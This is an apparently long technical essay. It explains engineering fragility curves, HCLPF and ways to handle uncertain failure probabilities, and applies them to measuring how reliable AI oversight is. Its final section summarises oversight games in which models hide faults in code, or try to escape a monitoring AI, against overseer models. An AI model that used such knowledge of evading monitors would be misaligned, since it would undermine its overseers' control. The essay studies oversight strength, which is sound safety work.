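Since M is unknown, there is one such curve for every value it might have. The curves have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, and a lower median shifts the curve to the left. Engineers label each curve with a confidence level Q. With probability Q, the true median is at least C_m exp(−β_U z_Q), where z_Q is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability Q. Putting that value in place of M gives

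$$F_Q(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(x/C_m) + \beta_U z_Q}{\beta_R}\right)$$

For Q = 95%, z_Q is 1.645, and the engineer is 95% confident that the true probability of failure at load x is no higher than this curve shows.

Averaging over all possible medians produces the mean curve. The logarithm of capacity is then the sum of a constant and two independent normal terms, so the variances add:

$$\bar F(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(x/C_m)}{\beta_C}\right), \qquad \beta_C = \sqrt{\beta_R^2 + \beta_U^2}$$

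Regulators often want a single figure for how much a component can safely take. The usual choice is the "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity, or HCLPF, which is the load at which engineers have 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 5%. Setting the 95% curve equal to 5% and solving for the load gives

$$\text{HCLPF} = C_m \exp\left[-1.65\,(\beta_R + \beta_U)\right]$$

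A hypothetical component has a median capacity of 1, a β_R of 0.2 and a β_U of 0.3. Its HCLPF is exp(−1.65 × (0.2 + 0.3)), or about 0.44. Its combined spread, β_C, is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. The table gives its probability of failure at three loads.

| Load | 5% confidence curve | Median (50%) curve | 95% confidence curve | Mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | under 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 5% | 1.1% |
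| 0.70 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 75% | 16% |
| 1.00 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% | 50% |

At a load of 0.70, the component will probably survive if the best estimate of its median capacity is right, but will probably fail if the median is near the bottom of its plausible range. The mean curve gives a 16% probability of failure, more than four times the figure on the median curve, because low values of the median capacity raise the average much more than high values lower it.

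When β_R and β_U are similar, the mean curve gives a failure probability of about 1% at the HCLPF, so engineers often treat the HCLPF as the load with a 1% failure probability on that curve. The probability at the HCLPF is exactly 1% if β_R and β_U are equal, rises as they diverge, and reaches 5% if one of them is zero. The load with a 1% failure probability on the mean curve is therefore never above the HCLPF, and engineers can use it as a cautious substitute.

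Swapping the two spreads in the example, so that β_R is 0.3 and β_U is 0.2, changes neither the HCLPF nor the mean curve, but it reduces the amount by which research could raise the HCLPF. If engineers eliminated all knowledge uncertainty and the median turned out to be 1, the HCLPF would rise to 0.72 with the original spreads but only to 0.61 with the swapped ones. When Ellingwood set every β_U to zero in an analysis of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania and kept the medians, the HCLPF of the whole plant rose from 0.32g to 0.54g, and the estimated probability of core damage roughly halved.

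### Adding the hazard curve

A fragility curve says nothing about how often loads occur. That information comes from a hazard curve, H(x), which gives the number of times a year that the load at the site exceeds x. Geologists and seismologists build it from historical earthquakes, instrument records and the positions of faults. The annual frequency of failure combines the two curves:

$$\lambda_f = \int_0^\infty \bar F(x)\left(-\frac{dH}{dx}\right)dx$$

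The term in brackets is the yearly rate of loads of about size x. The full expression is the interference integral again, with this rate replacing the probability density of a single load.

In practice, analysts can divide the loads into bands, multiply the frequency of each band by the component's probability of failure in that band, and add up the results. The next table shows this calculation for the component above, using its mean fragility curve and an invented hazard curve.

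| Load | Occurrences per 10,000 years | Failure probability | Expected failures per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.55% | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 7.8% | 1.57 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 27% | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 87% | 0.43 |

The total is 4.9 failures per 10,000 years, or about one every 2,000 years. Loads of 0.6 contribute the most, even though the component usually survives them, because they are ten times as common as loads of 1.0. The IAEA guide advises analysts to check that the contributions rise to a peak and then fall as load increases. If they are still rising at the largest load considered, the analysis has left out larger loads that matter.

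There is also a shortcut. Over the range that matters, many hazard curves are close to a power law, H(x) = kx^(−α), where a larger α means that strong earthquakes are rarer relative to weak ones. The failure frequency is the average of H(C) over the distribution of capacity, and for a lognormal capacity this average has a simple form:

$$\lambda_f = H(C_m)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\beta_C^2\right)$$

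The first factor is how often the load exceeds the median capacity, and the second is the penalty for not having a fixed, known capacity. In an example from Ellingwood, shaking at a site exceeds the safe-shutdown earthquake once in 2,500 years, α is 2.7, and a component has a median capacity of four times that earthquake. The load exceeds the median capacity about 9.5 times in a million years. With a β_R of 0.29 and no knowledge uncertainty, the penalty is 1.37, so the component fails about 13 times in a million years. Adding a β_U of 0.3 would raise the failure rate to about 18 in a million years.

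For real plants, the hazard curve is usually more uncertain than the fragility curve. Experts who study the same site disagree about its faults and how strongly the ground will shake, so analysts use several weighted hazard curves. Ellingwood found that the resulting estimates of core damage probability at Limerick spanned three orders of magnitude or more. Removing all knowledge uncertainty about the equipment hardly narrowed this range, while using a single hazard curve reduced it to less than one order of magnitude.

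Partly for this reason, engineers often do without the hazard curve. In a "seismic margin" study, they calculate the plant's HCLPF and compare it with a review earthquake, which in the eastern United States is typically two or three times the safe-shutdown earthquake. They learn whether the plant can withstand that earthquake with high confidence, but not how often it will fail. Leaving out the hazard curve also removes its larger uncertainty, so uncertainty in the fragility curves matters most.

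### Estimating the two spreads

The IAEA guide describes the development of most fragility curves as "quite subjective". In the most detailed method in common use, engineers start from the design calculations, which are deliberately cautious, and work out how cautious they were. They estimate a series of safety factors, such as the ratio of a wall's actual strength to the strength its design required. Each factor has a median and two spreads, β_R and β_U. Engineers multiply the design earthquake by all the medians to get C_m. The overall β_R is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual β_Rs, and they calculate the overall β_U in the same way.

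*Enhancing Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Inference by Identifying the Intensity Measure Range* (Mahanta, Bodda and colleagues, 2025) gives the factors for a three-storey concrete structure. The strength factor has a median of 2.74, and the factor for the energy the concrete can absorb as it deforms has a median of 2.41. A third factor, for how the structure responds to shaking, has a median of 1 but contributes most of the spread. Together they give a median capacity of 0.92g, a β_R of 0.28 and a β_U of 0.45, which imply an HCLPF of 0.27g.

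The same researchers then checked the median by simulating the structure in detail under 11 pairs of earthquake records at five intensities. These 55 runs gave a median of 0.75g, so the safety factors had overestimated it by almost a quarter, although engineers often assume that the method is conservative. The researchers also tried a method that needed fewer runs, starting with a rough median of 0.58g from a very simple model. They ran the detailed simulation six times and used Bayes' rule to give more weight to the fragility curves that best predicted which runs would end in failure. After three such rounds, or 18 runs, the estimate had risen to 0.73g.

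Manufacturers usually test equipment by shaking it only at a required level to show that it still works. If it passes, its true capacity remains unknown. Analysts usually take the test level as the HCLPF and borrow the two spreads from other components, so the estimated median capacity depends on the borrowed figures.

With even less information, an expert may offer only a low and a high value for capacity. Ellingwood shows how to turn these into a distribution. The median is the square root of their product. If the expert thinks there is a 10% chance that capacity lies outside the range, the spread is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the high value to the low one, divided by 3.29. A range from 0.5 to 2 then gives a median of 1 and a spread of 0.42. If the expert had meant a 32% chance, the divisor would be 2 and the spread 0.69. Such estimates depend heavily on how well experts judge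 their own uncertainty.

### Generic spreads

A plant has hundreds of components, and engineers analyse only the most important ones in detail. For the rest they commonly use a "hybrid" method. They calculate a cautious capacity from fixed rules, calibrated so that the probability of failure at that capacity is about 1%. Then they assume generic spreads and work back to the median. *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2012), which EPRI, the power industry's research institute, drafted after the Fukushima accident, recommends a β_R of 0.24 for everything. The recommended β_U ranges from 0.26 for structures and for large passive equipment near the ground to 0.38 for active equipment high in a building.

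EPRI defends the generic values by arguing that the spread makes little difference to the final risk. Compared with a combined spread of 0.4, a spread of 0.3 raises the failure frequency by about half, and a spread of 0.6 lowers it by about 40%. A wider spread lowers the risk here because the calculation holds the 1% capacity fixed, so a wider spread implies a higher median. The power-law shortcut, with Ellingwood's α of 2.7, gives almost the same figures. But if analysts hold the median fixed instead, raising the spread from 0.3 to 0.6 makes failure 2.7 times as frequent. The generic values are therefore fairly harmless only where engineers have a reliable independent estimate of the 1% capacity.

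Sometimes that estimate is wrong. Talaat and Anup (2020), in *An Improved Hybrid Method to Develop Seismic Fragilities*, describe an air-handling unit whose weak point was its anchorage. The hybrid method assumed a β_U of 0.38 and gave a median of 0.52g and an HCLPF of 0.18g. Detailed analysis gave a β_U of 0.78, a median of 0.86g and an HCLPF of 0.15g. The unit's median capacity was higher than the hybrid method implied, but the capacity engineers could be highly confident in was lower. Talaat and Anup call this a special case, in which the interaction of soil and building made the shaking at the unit unusually uncertain. They trace the problem to the fixed rules, which overestimate the 1% capacity when most of the uncertainty lies in the demand on a component rather than its strength.

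The standard model also treats β_R as known exactly and assigns all epistemic uncertainty to the median. When Ellingwood made β_R uncertain too, the HCLPF of Limerick's main accident sequences fell by about 18% and the probability of core damage rose by about 30%. Hierarchical models do this more generally by giving the spreads their own distributions.

### Doubtful tails and missing failures

Engineers chose the lognormal shape partly for convenience and partly because a product of many independent factors tends towards it, just as a sum tends towards a normal distribution. Yamada and colleagues point out that the lognormal describes metal fatigue and the sizes of small particles well, but that its far tails shouldn't be considered accurate even there. The lognormal also gives every component a tiny chance of having almost no strength, whereas real components have some minimum strength.

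To test how much the shape matters, Ellingwood replaced the lognormal at Limerick with a Weibull distribution, another common choice for the strength of materials, with the same median and relative spread. The average core damage probability roughly tripled and the HCLPF fell by as much as a third. At another plant, Maine Yankee, the choice made little difference. Cutting off the lower tail of the lognormal also had little effect in his typical case, because 90% of the risk came from earthquakes between about 0.5 and 1.25 times the median capacity. The cut mattered more when capacity varied widely or when strong earthquakes were much rarer than weak ones. The unreliable far tail is therefore often irrelevant for equipment with modest spreads, but it may matter for a capacity that engineers know much less well.

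Another weakness is that load is measured by a single number. In *Seismic Fragility Analysis for Structures, Systems, and Components of Nuclear Power Plants*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2015) calculated the HCLPF of one heat exchanger using two standard descriptions of how an earthquake's energy is spread over different frequencies. In terms of peak ground acceleration, one description gave 0.26g and the other 0.34g, a difference of 24%. They then switched to acceleration at the heat exchanger's own main frequency, which should predict damage better. The results still differed by 22%, and the description that had given the lower capacity now gave the higher one. Capacity should be a property of the heat exchanger, but a single number could not capture everything about the shaking that affected it.

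Components can also fail in more than one way. A battery rack may break loose from its anchors, or one of its columns may buckle. Analysts usually report only the weakest failure mode. Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, simulated two modes with median capacities only 5% apart. The weaker mode alone accounted for 76% of the true failure frequency when the two were weakly correlated and 91% when they were strongly correlated. The error from ignoring the stronger mode almost vanished when the other was much weaker.

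Fragility curves omit some causes of failure. Ellingwood notes that fragility models had not systematically included design and construction errors, and the IAEA guide says that earthquake assessments had generally left out operator error for lack of data. The second omission is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the method to human overseers.

### A fragility curve for oversight

For AI oversight, the horizontal axis would be the difficulty of what people oversee, and the vertical axis would be the probability that they fail. If the failure event is a missed error, the curve shows how often reviewers miss errors of each difficulty. β_R would cover variation between reviews and between errors with the same difficulty score, and β_U would cover the assessor's uncertainty about the team's true median. The counterpart of the hazard curve would be how often the AI system makes errors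 of each difficulty. On scales where difficulty can be negative, as in item response theory, the assessor would add two normal terms to the median instead of multiplying it by two lognormal factors.

Suppose an error's difficulty is measured by the time a specialist needs to find it, and a review team has an estimated median capacity of 60 minutes. With the invented spreads above (β_R = 0.2 and β_U = 0.3), the team's HCLPF would be 26 minutes, so the assessor could say with 95% confidence that the team misses at most 5% of errors that take 26 minutes to find. For errors that take 42 minutes, the mean curve gives a miss rate of 16%, but the team's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 75%.

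## Ranges and distributions for the failure probability

Fragility curves allow for doubt about the median capacity, but engineers usually treat its random spread and the shape of its distribution as known. An assessor of AI oversight will often have to guess these too, along with the mean and spread of the load. In the standard example, capacity has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and the failure probability is 0.27%. That figure is correct only if all four inputs are correct. Each set of inputs the assessor considers possible gives its own failure probability, so the calculation produces a range or distribution of probabilities. The assessor then has to decide whether to report the whole range or distribution, its upper end or its average.

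### When only the mean capacity is uncertain

Suppose the assessor knows three of the inputs but is unsure of the mean capacity. The assessor's best estimate is 50, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 represents the uncertainty in that estimate. This standard deviation is separate from the one, also 10, that describes how capacity varies from one occasion to the next.

| True mean capacity | Failure probability |
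|---|---|
| 30 | 17.7% |
| 40 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.27% |
| 60 | 0.01% |
| 70 | 0.0002% |

The assessor can average over all possible means by treating doubt about the mean as a third source of variation in the margin. The variances add to 100 + 16 + 100 = 216, so the averaged failure probability is Φ(−30/√216), or 2.1%. This is almost eight times the original 0.27%, although the best estimate of every input has not changed.

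The average failure probability rises, as it did for the mean fragility curve, because a probability near zero can rise much further than it can fall. If the mean capacity is 10 lower than expected, the failure probability rises by 2.9 percentage points, but if the mean capacity is 10 higher, the probability falls by less than 0.3 points. A minority of bad cases therefore dominates the average. In this example, the true failure probability has a 79% chance of being below 2.1% and a 5% chance of being above 10%.

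There is a general formula for cases where the reliability index is itself uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

$$\bar P_f = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}\right)$$

Here m is 2.79 and s is 10/10.77, or 0.93, so the index falls to 2.04. Der Kiureghian (2008), in *Analysis of structural reliability under parameter uncertainties*, calls this lower figure the predictive reliability index and derives an approximation for more complicated problems. Dividing by a number greater than 1 moves the index towards zero, which raises failure probabilities below 50% and lowers those above it. Averaging can also lower a small probability if the doubt is lopsided, for example if the assessor thinks the mean capacity is either 50 or 70.

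A modest number of measurements leaves much of this uncertainty in place. In *Statistical Inference for Reliability from Stress Strength Relationships*, Reiser and Guttman (1984) ran 5,000 simulations of an engineer who measures ten loads and ten capacities when the true failure probability is 1%. Averaging over the uncertain means and spreads gave an average estimate of 2.6%, while putting the sample means and spreads directly into the formula for normal distributions gave about 1.5%. They preferred the second method because it came closer to the truth, but it can make a single estimate look more certain than it is. For a real mechanical component with 32 measurements of each quantity, the formula gives 0.6%, but the engineers could say with 90% confidence only that the failure probability was below 1.8%.

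### Bounds on the distributions

An assessor may have no good reason to describe uncertainty about the mean capacity with a normal distribution or any other. A probability box, or p-box, requires only bounds. It consists of two curves with the true cumulative distribution somewhere between them. Li and colleagues applied p-boxes to the standard example. They gave the capacity a mean between 45 and 55 and a standard deviation between 9 and 11, and the load a mean between 18 and 22 and a standard deviation between 3 and 5.

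They first assumed that both distributions were normal. The failure probability is then highest when the mean capacity is at its lowest and the other three inputs are at their highest, and lowest in the opposite case. A million random combinations gave a range from 0.005% to 2.8%. (Calculating the two extremes exactly gives 0.0048% and 2.85%, since random combinations rarely land on the corners.)

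Setting one input at a time to its worst value shows which input raises the failure probability most. Lowering the mean capacity to 45 raises it from 0.27% to 1.0%. The failure probability rises to 0.52% with the worst value for the capacity's standard deviation, 0.47% with the worst mean load, and 0.37% with the worst value for the load's standard deviation. An assessor who has these ranges and can fund only one study should study the mean capacity.

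Li and colleagues then dropped the assumption of normality and allowed any distribution that stayed between the two curves. For the upper bound, they took the lowest capacity and the highest load that the curves permit at each percentile. The range widened only slightly, to between 0.004% and 3.0%. This result depends on how the bounds were drawn, so it may not mean that the shape hardly matters. The upper figure follows if the two curves are the outer edges of the same family of normal distributions. The permitted distributions could then have odd shapes in the middle, but their tails could be no fatter than those of the worst normal curve.

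Both ranges span a factor of more than 500, which Li and colleagues consider too wide for a meaningful analysis. The upper end may still be enough when the only question is whether an existing structure is safe, but they warn that relying on it alone can be too conservative for a new design.

### Fuzzy probabilities

Li and colleagues use fuzzy sets to find out how the range would shrink if the assessor learned more, which a p-box does not show. A fuzzy set gives each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For the mean capacity, membership is 1 at 50 and falls linearly to 0 at 45 and 55, and they treat the other inputs the same way. Keeping only the values whose membership is at least a chosen level turns each set back into a range, and they calculate a p-box from the ranges at each level.

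At level 0, the result is the full range from the p-box. At level 1, the inputs have no uncertainty, and the failure probability is 0.27%. At level 0.5, every input range is half as wide, and the failure probability lies between 0.05% and 1.0%. Halving the input ranges therefore cuts the worst-case failure probability by almost two-thirds, so collecting data looks worthwhile.

In other problems, the upper bound may stay the same at every level, and more data will then not help someone who cares only about the worst case. If neither bound moves much, the model may have left out an important source of uncertainty. The method does not identify which input is responsible, and Li and colleagues note that suitable tools for this do not yet exist.

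### A distribution over failure probabilities

The third method describes uncertainty about the inputs with probability distributions, as in the simplest case above. This is a hierarchical model, with an outer layer for knowledge uncertainty and an inner layer for random variation. A computer draws a set of inputs from the outer layer, calculates the failure probability for that set, and repeats this many times.

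Li and colleagues gave each of the four inputs a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, and drew a million sets of input values. The failure probability averaged 2.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. Its 95% interval ran from about two in a hundred million to 16%. Most values were near zero, with a long tail of high values.

These results are not directly comparable with the p-box because the hierarchical model assumed much more uncertainty. Its standard deviation for the mean capacity was 10, while the p-box limited the mean to between 45 and 55. The better comparison is with the simplest case, in which only the mean capacity was uncertain, also with a standard deviation of 10. The average failure probability in that case was 2.1%, so uncertainty about the other three inputs added very little.

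Data can also update a hierarchical model through Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues added five invented measurements of capacity, averaging 43.6, and five of load, averaging 31. Both averages were less favourable than the original estimates of 50 and 20. The standard deviation of the failure probability fell from 2.2 to 0.8 times its mean, which they describe as a 63% reduction in relative uncertainty. They also say that the 95% interval narrowed. The ratio between its ends did shrink, but the distance between them grew. The new interval ran from 0.37% to 24%, and its upper end was almost half as high again as before.

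The second example from Li and colleagues, the foundation of a building, shows a larger shift. With fixed inputs, the foundation had a failure probability of 3.9%. The p-box gave a range from 0.3% to 22%, and the hierarchical model gave an average of 5.3% with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 16%. After they added five published soil measurements, that interval ran from 11% to 55%, well above the original 3.9%. If an assessor of AI oversight starts from guesses, early measurements may move the whole range as well as narrow it.

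### Choosing among the methods

Li and colleagues recommend p-boxes when information is scarce and safety is at stake, because the worst case may determine the decision. If the range is too wide to support a decision, they suggest fuzzy sets to test whether better information would narrow it. They reserve hierarchical models, which take more computing, for cases with enough data or expert knowledge to justify probability distributions for the inputs. For critical decisions, they advise trying several methods and checking whether they lead to the same decision. They advise most strongly against calculating a failure probability from random variation alone when there is also uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

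The choice can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees on the best estimates. Suppose a regulator permits an AI deployment only if the failure probability is below 1%. In the standard example, the best estimate is 0.27%, which meets the limit. If the mean capacity has a standard deviation of 10, the averaged probability is 2.1%, which exceeds it. The upper end of the p-box, about 3%, also exceeds it. Yet with the same standard deviation, there is a 69% chance that the true failure probability is below the limit.

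### How much the shape matters

All these calculations use normal curves or bounds built from them. An assessor who knows just the margin's mean (30) and variance (116) can conclude only that the failure probability is at most 11.4%, using Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's.

The proof is short. Let X be the amount by which the margin falls short of its mean m, so that failure requires X to be greater than m. X has a mean of zero and the same variance as the margin, σ². For any positive number t, failure makes (X + t)² greater than (m + t)². A quantity that is never negative can exceed a given level with a probability no higher than its mean divided by that level. The mean of (X + t)² is σ² + t², so

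$$P_f \le \frac{\sigma^2 + t^2}{(m + t)^2}$$

This holds for every t, and the bound is tightest when t = σ²/m, which gives

$$P_f \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m^2} = \frac{116}{116 + 900} = 11.4\%$$

The bound cannot be tightened, because some distributions come arbitrarily close to it. In these, the margin is about 34 on 88.6% of occasions and just below zero on the rest. This could describe a review team that usually has ample spare capacity but falls slightly short of the load on about one occasion in nine.

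The next table gives the failure probability for several shapes with the same mean and variance of the margin.

| Shape of the margin's distribution | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform, with all values in a fixed range equally likely | 0 |
| Normal | 0.27% |
| Logistic, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails | 0.64% |
| Laplace, with a sharp peak and exponential tails | 0.97% |
| Exponential tail on the low side only | 2.3% |
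| Worst case with a single peak | 5.1% |
| Worst case of any shape | 11.4% |

Uncertain inputs weaken the guarantee further. With the least favorable combination of values in Li and colleagues' ranges, the margin has a mean of 23 and a variance of 146, so Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 21.6%. Their own upper bound, which doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, is much lower at 3.0% because it still depends on thin tails.

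The worst case may be unrealistic, but the distribution of AI oversight capacity could easily have a fat lower tail. Suppose a monitoring tool is down on 1% of occasions, leaving no capacity, and that capacity otherwise follows the standard example. The mean capacity falls only from 50 to 49.5, and its standard deviation rises only from 10 to 11.1. With these figures, the normal formula gives a failure probability of 0.63%. The true value is 1.26%, twice as high, because oversight fails during every outage. An assessor would learn more from the outage log than from a better estimate of mean capacity.

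### One probability or two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers disagree about whether to report a single averaged probability or to separate random variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The distinction makes no difference to a single bet. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of official guidance on earthquake hazards, illustrates this with a coin toss. The outcome is random before the toss, then fixed but unknown until someone looks at the coin. A rational person would accept the same bets before the toss as after it, as long as no one has looked.

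The panel also objected that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly arbitrary. One geologist may treat earthquakes as striking at random across a region, while another models a set of faults whose number and positions are uncertain. If little is known about the faults, both will calculate about the same average hazard, but the second will report far more knowledge uncertainty and so a much wider range. A decision based on the range would then depend on which model the geologist chose.

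Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen nevertheless give a reason to separate random variation from ignorance: shared ignorance links events that would otherwise be independent. Suppose a company has two review teams with the same training and tools, and is in serious trouble only if both fail on the same day. The teams handle separate work, and each has an averaged failure probability of 2.1%. If all the uncertainty were random variation, both would fail on 0.04% of days. But if part of it is ignorance of a mean capacity that the teams share, the probability is 0.31%, about seven times as high, because a lower mean than expected weakens both teams. The probability of both failing therefore can't be worked out from the 2.1% alone.

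Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's other reason is that the distinction identifies what research could improve. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* recommends calculating an "information value", which is the expected gain from learning an uncertain quantity before making a decision. Suppose a deployment brings a benefit of 1 unit per occasion and a failure causes a loss of 100 units. With an averaged failure probability of 2.1%, the company should not deploy. If it could first learn the true mean capacity, it would deploy in 69% of cases and its expected gain would be 0.55 units per occasion, which is the most it should pay per occasion for a study.

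Separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty carelessly can also mislead. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015) shows that engineers who simulate cracks in nuclear piping can mistake one kind of range for another. In the standard example, the failure probability is 0.007% if the load is 12 and 1.4% if it is 28. These are the risks on a day with a low load and a day with a high load, but an analyst who sorted the simulations by load could present them as the limits of uncertainty around the overall failure probability of 0.27%. If the four inputs are known, 0.27% is exact, and the range shows only how sensitive the outcome is to the load.

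Defenders of interval methods object to averaging itself. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argue that two-layer simulations often require assumptions that nobody can justify. In an email exchange published as *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020), Ferson gives the example of an analyst who knows only the bounds of two quantities but treats all values within them as equally likely and the quantities as independent. With Li and colleagues' ranges, the gap between mean capacity and mean load could be anything from 23 to 37, but these assumptions would give it only a 1.25% chance of being below 24. The analyst would be nearly certain that the worst values will not occur, despite having no information about which values are likely.

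People also disagree about what an averaged probability means. *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) points out that simulation cannot handle partial ignorance if a probability has to be a frequency. In the standard example, a team with a mean capacity of 50 will fail on 0.27% of occasions in the long run, and a team with a mean of 40 will fail on 3.2%. The averaged probability of 2.1% will match a team's long-run failure rate only if its mean capacity is about 42.

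Bayesians reply that a probability can express a degree of belief. Vrouwenvelder (2014) argues in *Reliability based structural design* that engineers rarely have enough data to estimate frequencies, and that treating both kinds of uncertainty alike lets them combine everything they know in one decision. An interval offers no way to weigh a small chance of a very weak review team against the cost of hiring more reviewers. In the email exchange, Ullrika Sahlin also favours degrees of belief, but would replace a precise probability with a range when the assessor has reservations about it. Ferson accepts distributions for error from small samples, but his main concern is bias whose size and direction are poorly known.

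An assessor of AI oversight is likely to face both kinds of uncertainty. Testing reviewers on a limited number of planted errors leaves sampling error, which a distribution describes well. Reviewers may also be more alert in a test than at work, and there may be no data on how much this biases the result. A mixed calculation can use a distribution for the sampling error and a range for the bias. Suppose sampling error gives the mean capacity a standard deviation of 10, and the test may have overstated the mean by anything from 0 to 10. The failure probability, averaged over the sampling error, then lies between 2.1% and 8.7%. This range is less tidy than a single figure, but it avoids inventing probabilities for the bias.

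An assessor can also report how likely the failure probability is to exceed a limit, as *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes for engineers who design tall buildings. In the case where only the mean capacity is uncertain, there is a 31% chance that the failure probability is above 1%. Nuclear engineers' HCLPF is based on a similar statement. A regulator can act on such a figure without agreeing that decisions should be based on the average failure probability, but calculating it still requires a distribution for the mean capacity.

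The National Academies panel generally favoured averages, but it made an exception for cases where new knowledge may change the average during a project. If the estimated hazard at a nuclear plant rises above a legal limit, the owner may have to pay for expensive rebuilding, but the owner gains little if the estimate falls by the same amount. A company that dismisses most of its reviewers because the estimated failure probability is 0.27% takes a similar risk. If later tests show that the mean capacity is 40, the estimate rises to 3.2%, and the reviewers who could have done more of the checking may have left.

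## Oversight games that measure both sides

The means and spreads in the standard example are invented. One way to replace them with measurements is to rate overseers and AI systems from the results of competitive games. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used games between two AI models, in which one (the "Houdini") tries to defeat oversight and the other (the "Guard") tries to stop it. It aimed to estimate how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger opponent, with a view to numerical safety targets like those for aircraft and reactors.

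### Elo ratings as load and capacity

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If the overseer's rating is R_C and its opponent's is R_L, then

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_L - R_C)/400}}$$

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, and 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind. The constants 10 and 400 in the Elo formula are chess conventions.

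This formula is a load-capacity model. Suppose that each side's performance on one occasion is its rating plus random noise. The opponent's performance is the load, L, and the overseer's is the capacity, C. Suppose also that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that engineers use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. The cumulative distribution of capacity is then

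$$F_C(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x - R_C)/s}\right)$$

where s sets the spread, and load has the same form with R_L in place of R_C. Substituting both into the interference integral, with u = e^(−x/s), a = e^(R_C/s) and b = e^(R_L/s), gives

$$P(L > C) = \int_0^\infty b\,e^{-bu}\,e^{-au}\,du = \frac{b}{a + b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(R_C - R_L)/s}}$$

This is a logistic function of the rating gap. If s is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, it equals the Elo probability that the overseer loses.

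Each side's performance then has a standard deviation of 223 points, and the margin between them has a standard deviation of 315 points. An overseer with a 400-point lead has a reliability index of 400/315, or 1.27, and fails 9.1% of the time under the Elo formula. A normal distribution with the same spread gives 10.2%, so the shape of the distribution makes little difference at this lead. It makes a much larger difference when failures are rare. With a 1,200-point lead, the Elo formula gives a failure probability of 0.1%, while the normal distribution gives 0.007%.

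A 400-point lead gives an AI system the same chance of beating its overseer as if the two were evenly matched but the AI got ten independent attempts and only its best one counted. Each of the 11 performances, ten by the AI and one by the overseer, is equally likely to be the best, so the AI wins 10 times out of 11. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same fact to measure how efficiently AI agents use computing power, since ten times as many independent attempts always add 400 points. An overseer would gain as much from ten independent reviews, although reviewers with the same training are unlikely to be independent.

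Elo also assumes that every player's performance varies by the same amount from game to game, so it does not measure an overseer's consistency. An unusually consistent overseer would beat weak opponents more often than its rating predicts, and strong ones less often.

### Two ratings for each model

Engels and colleagues tested 14 models in four games. For each game, they recorded how often every overseer beat every opponent, then found the ratings that best fitted those win rates. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

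They measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The models ranged from 1103 points for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. Engels and colleagues expected game ratings to depend on general ability, g, in three stages:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

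Below g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points to the game rating. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so further gains in general ability don't raise its rating. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw.

To check this shape, the researchers had models write programs to play a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models' ratings showed the floor, the slope and the ceiling. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to choose between the full curve and simpler versions, such as a straight line.

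In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret opponent. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers, who act as overseers, improved more. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges which is right. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were not harder to judge. This held for three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither side improved much.

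In the code review game, one model tries to hide a fault in a working program and another decides whether the program contains one. Overseers started with an advantage, but their opponents gained more from general ability. More capable opponents were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable opponents. In this game, then, opponents' capability mainly raised P(M), the probability of misbehaviour, rather than the probability that the overseer fails given misbehaviour.

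The wargame simulates five months at a fictional company whose AI tries to escape while another AI monitors it. A third model narrates and decides whether the escape succeeded. More capable monitors did better. The paper describes the escaping AI's rating as mostly constant as capability increases, while its authors' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes it as rising more slowly and less consistently than the monitor's. In both descriptions, the monitor gains more from added capability than the escaping AI does.

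### Nested oversight

A weak overseer might do better by working in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If it succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the system that people wanted to oversee. Every step has to succeed, so for n steps,

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(G_j, H_j)$$

where G_j and H_j are the ratings of the overseer and its opponent at step j, and p is the Elo formula.

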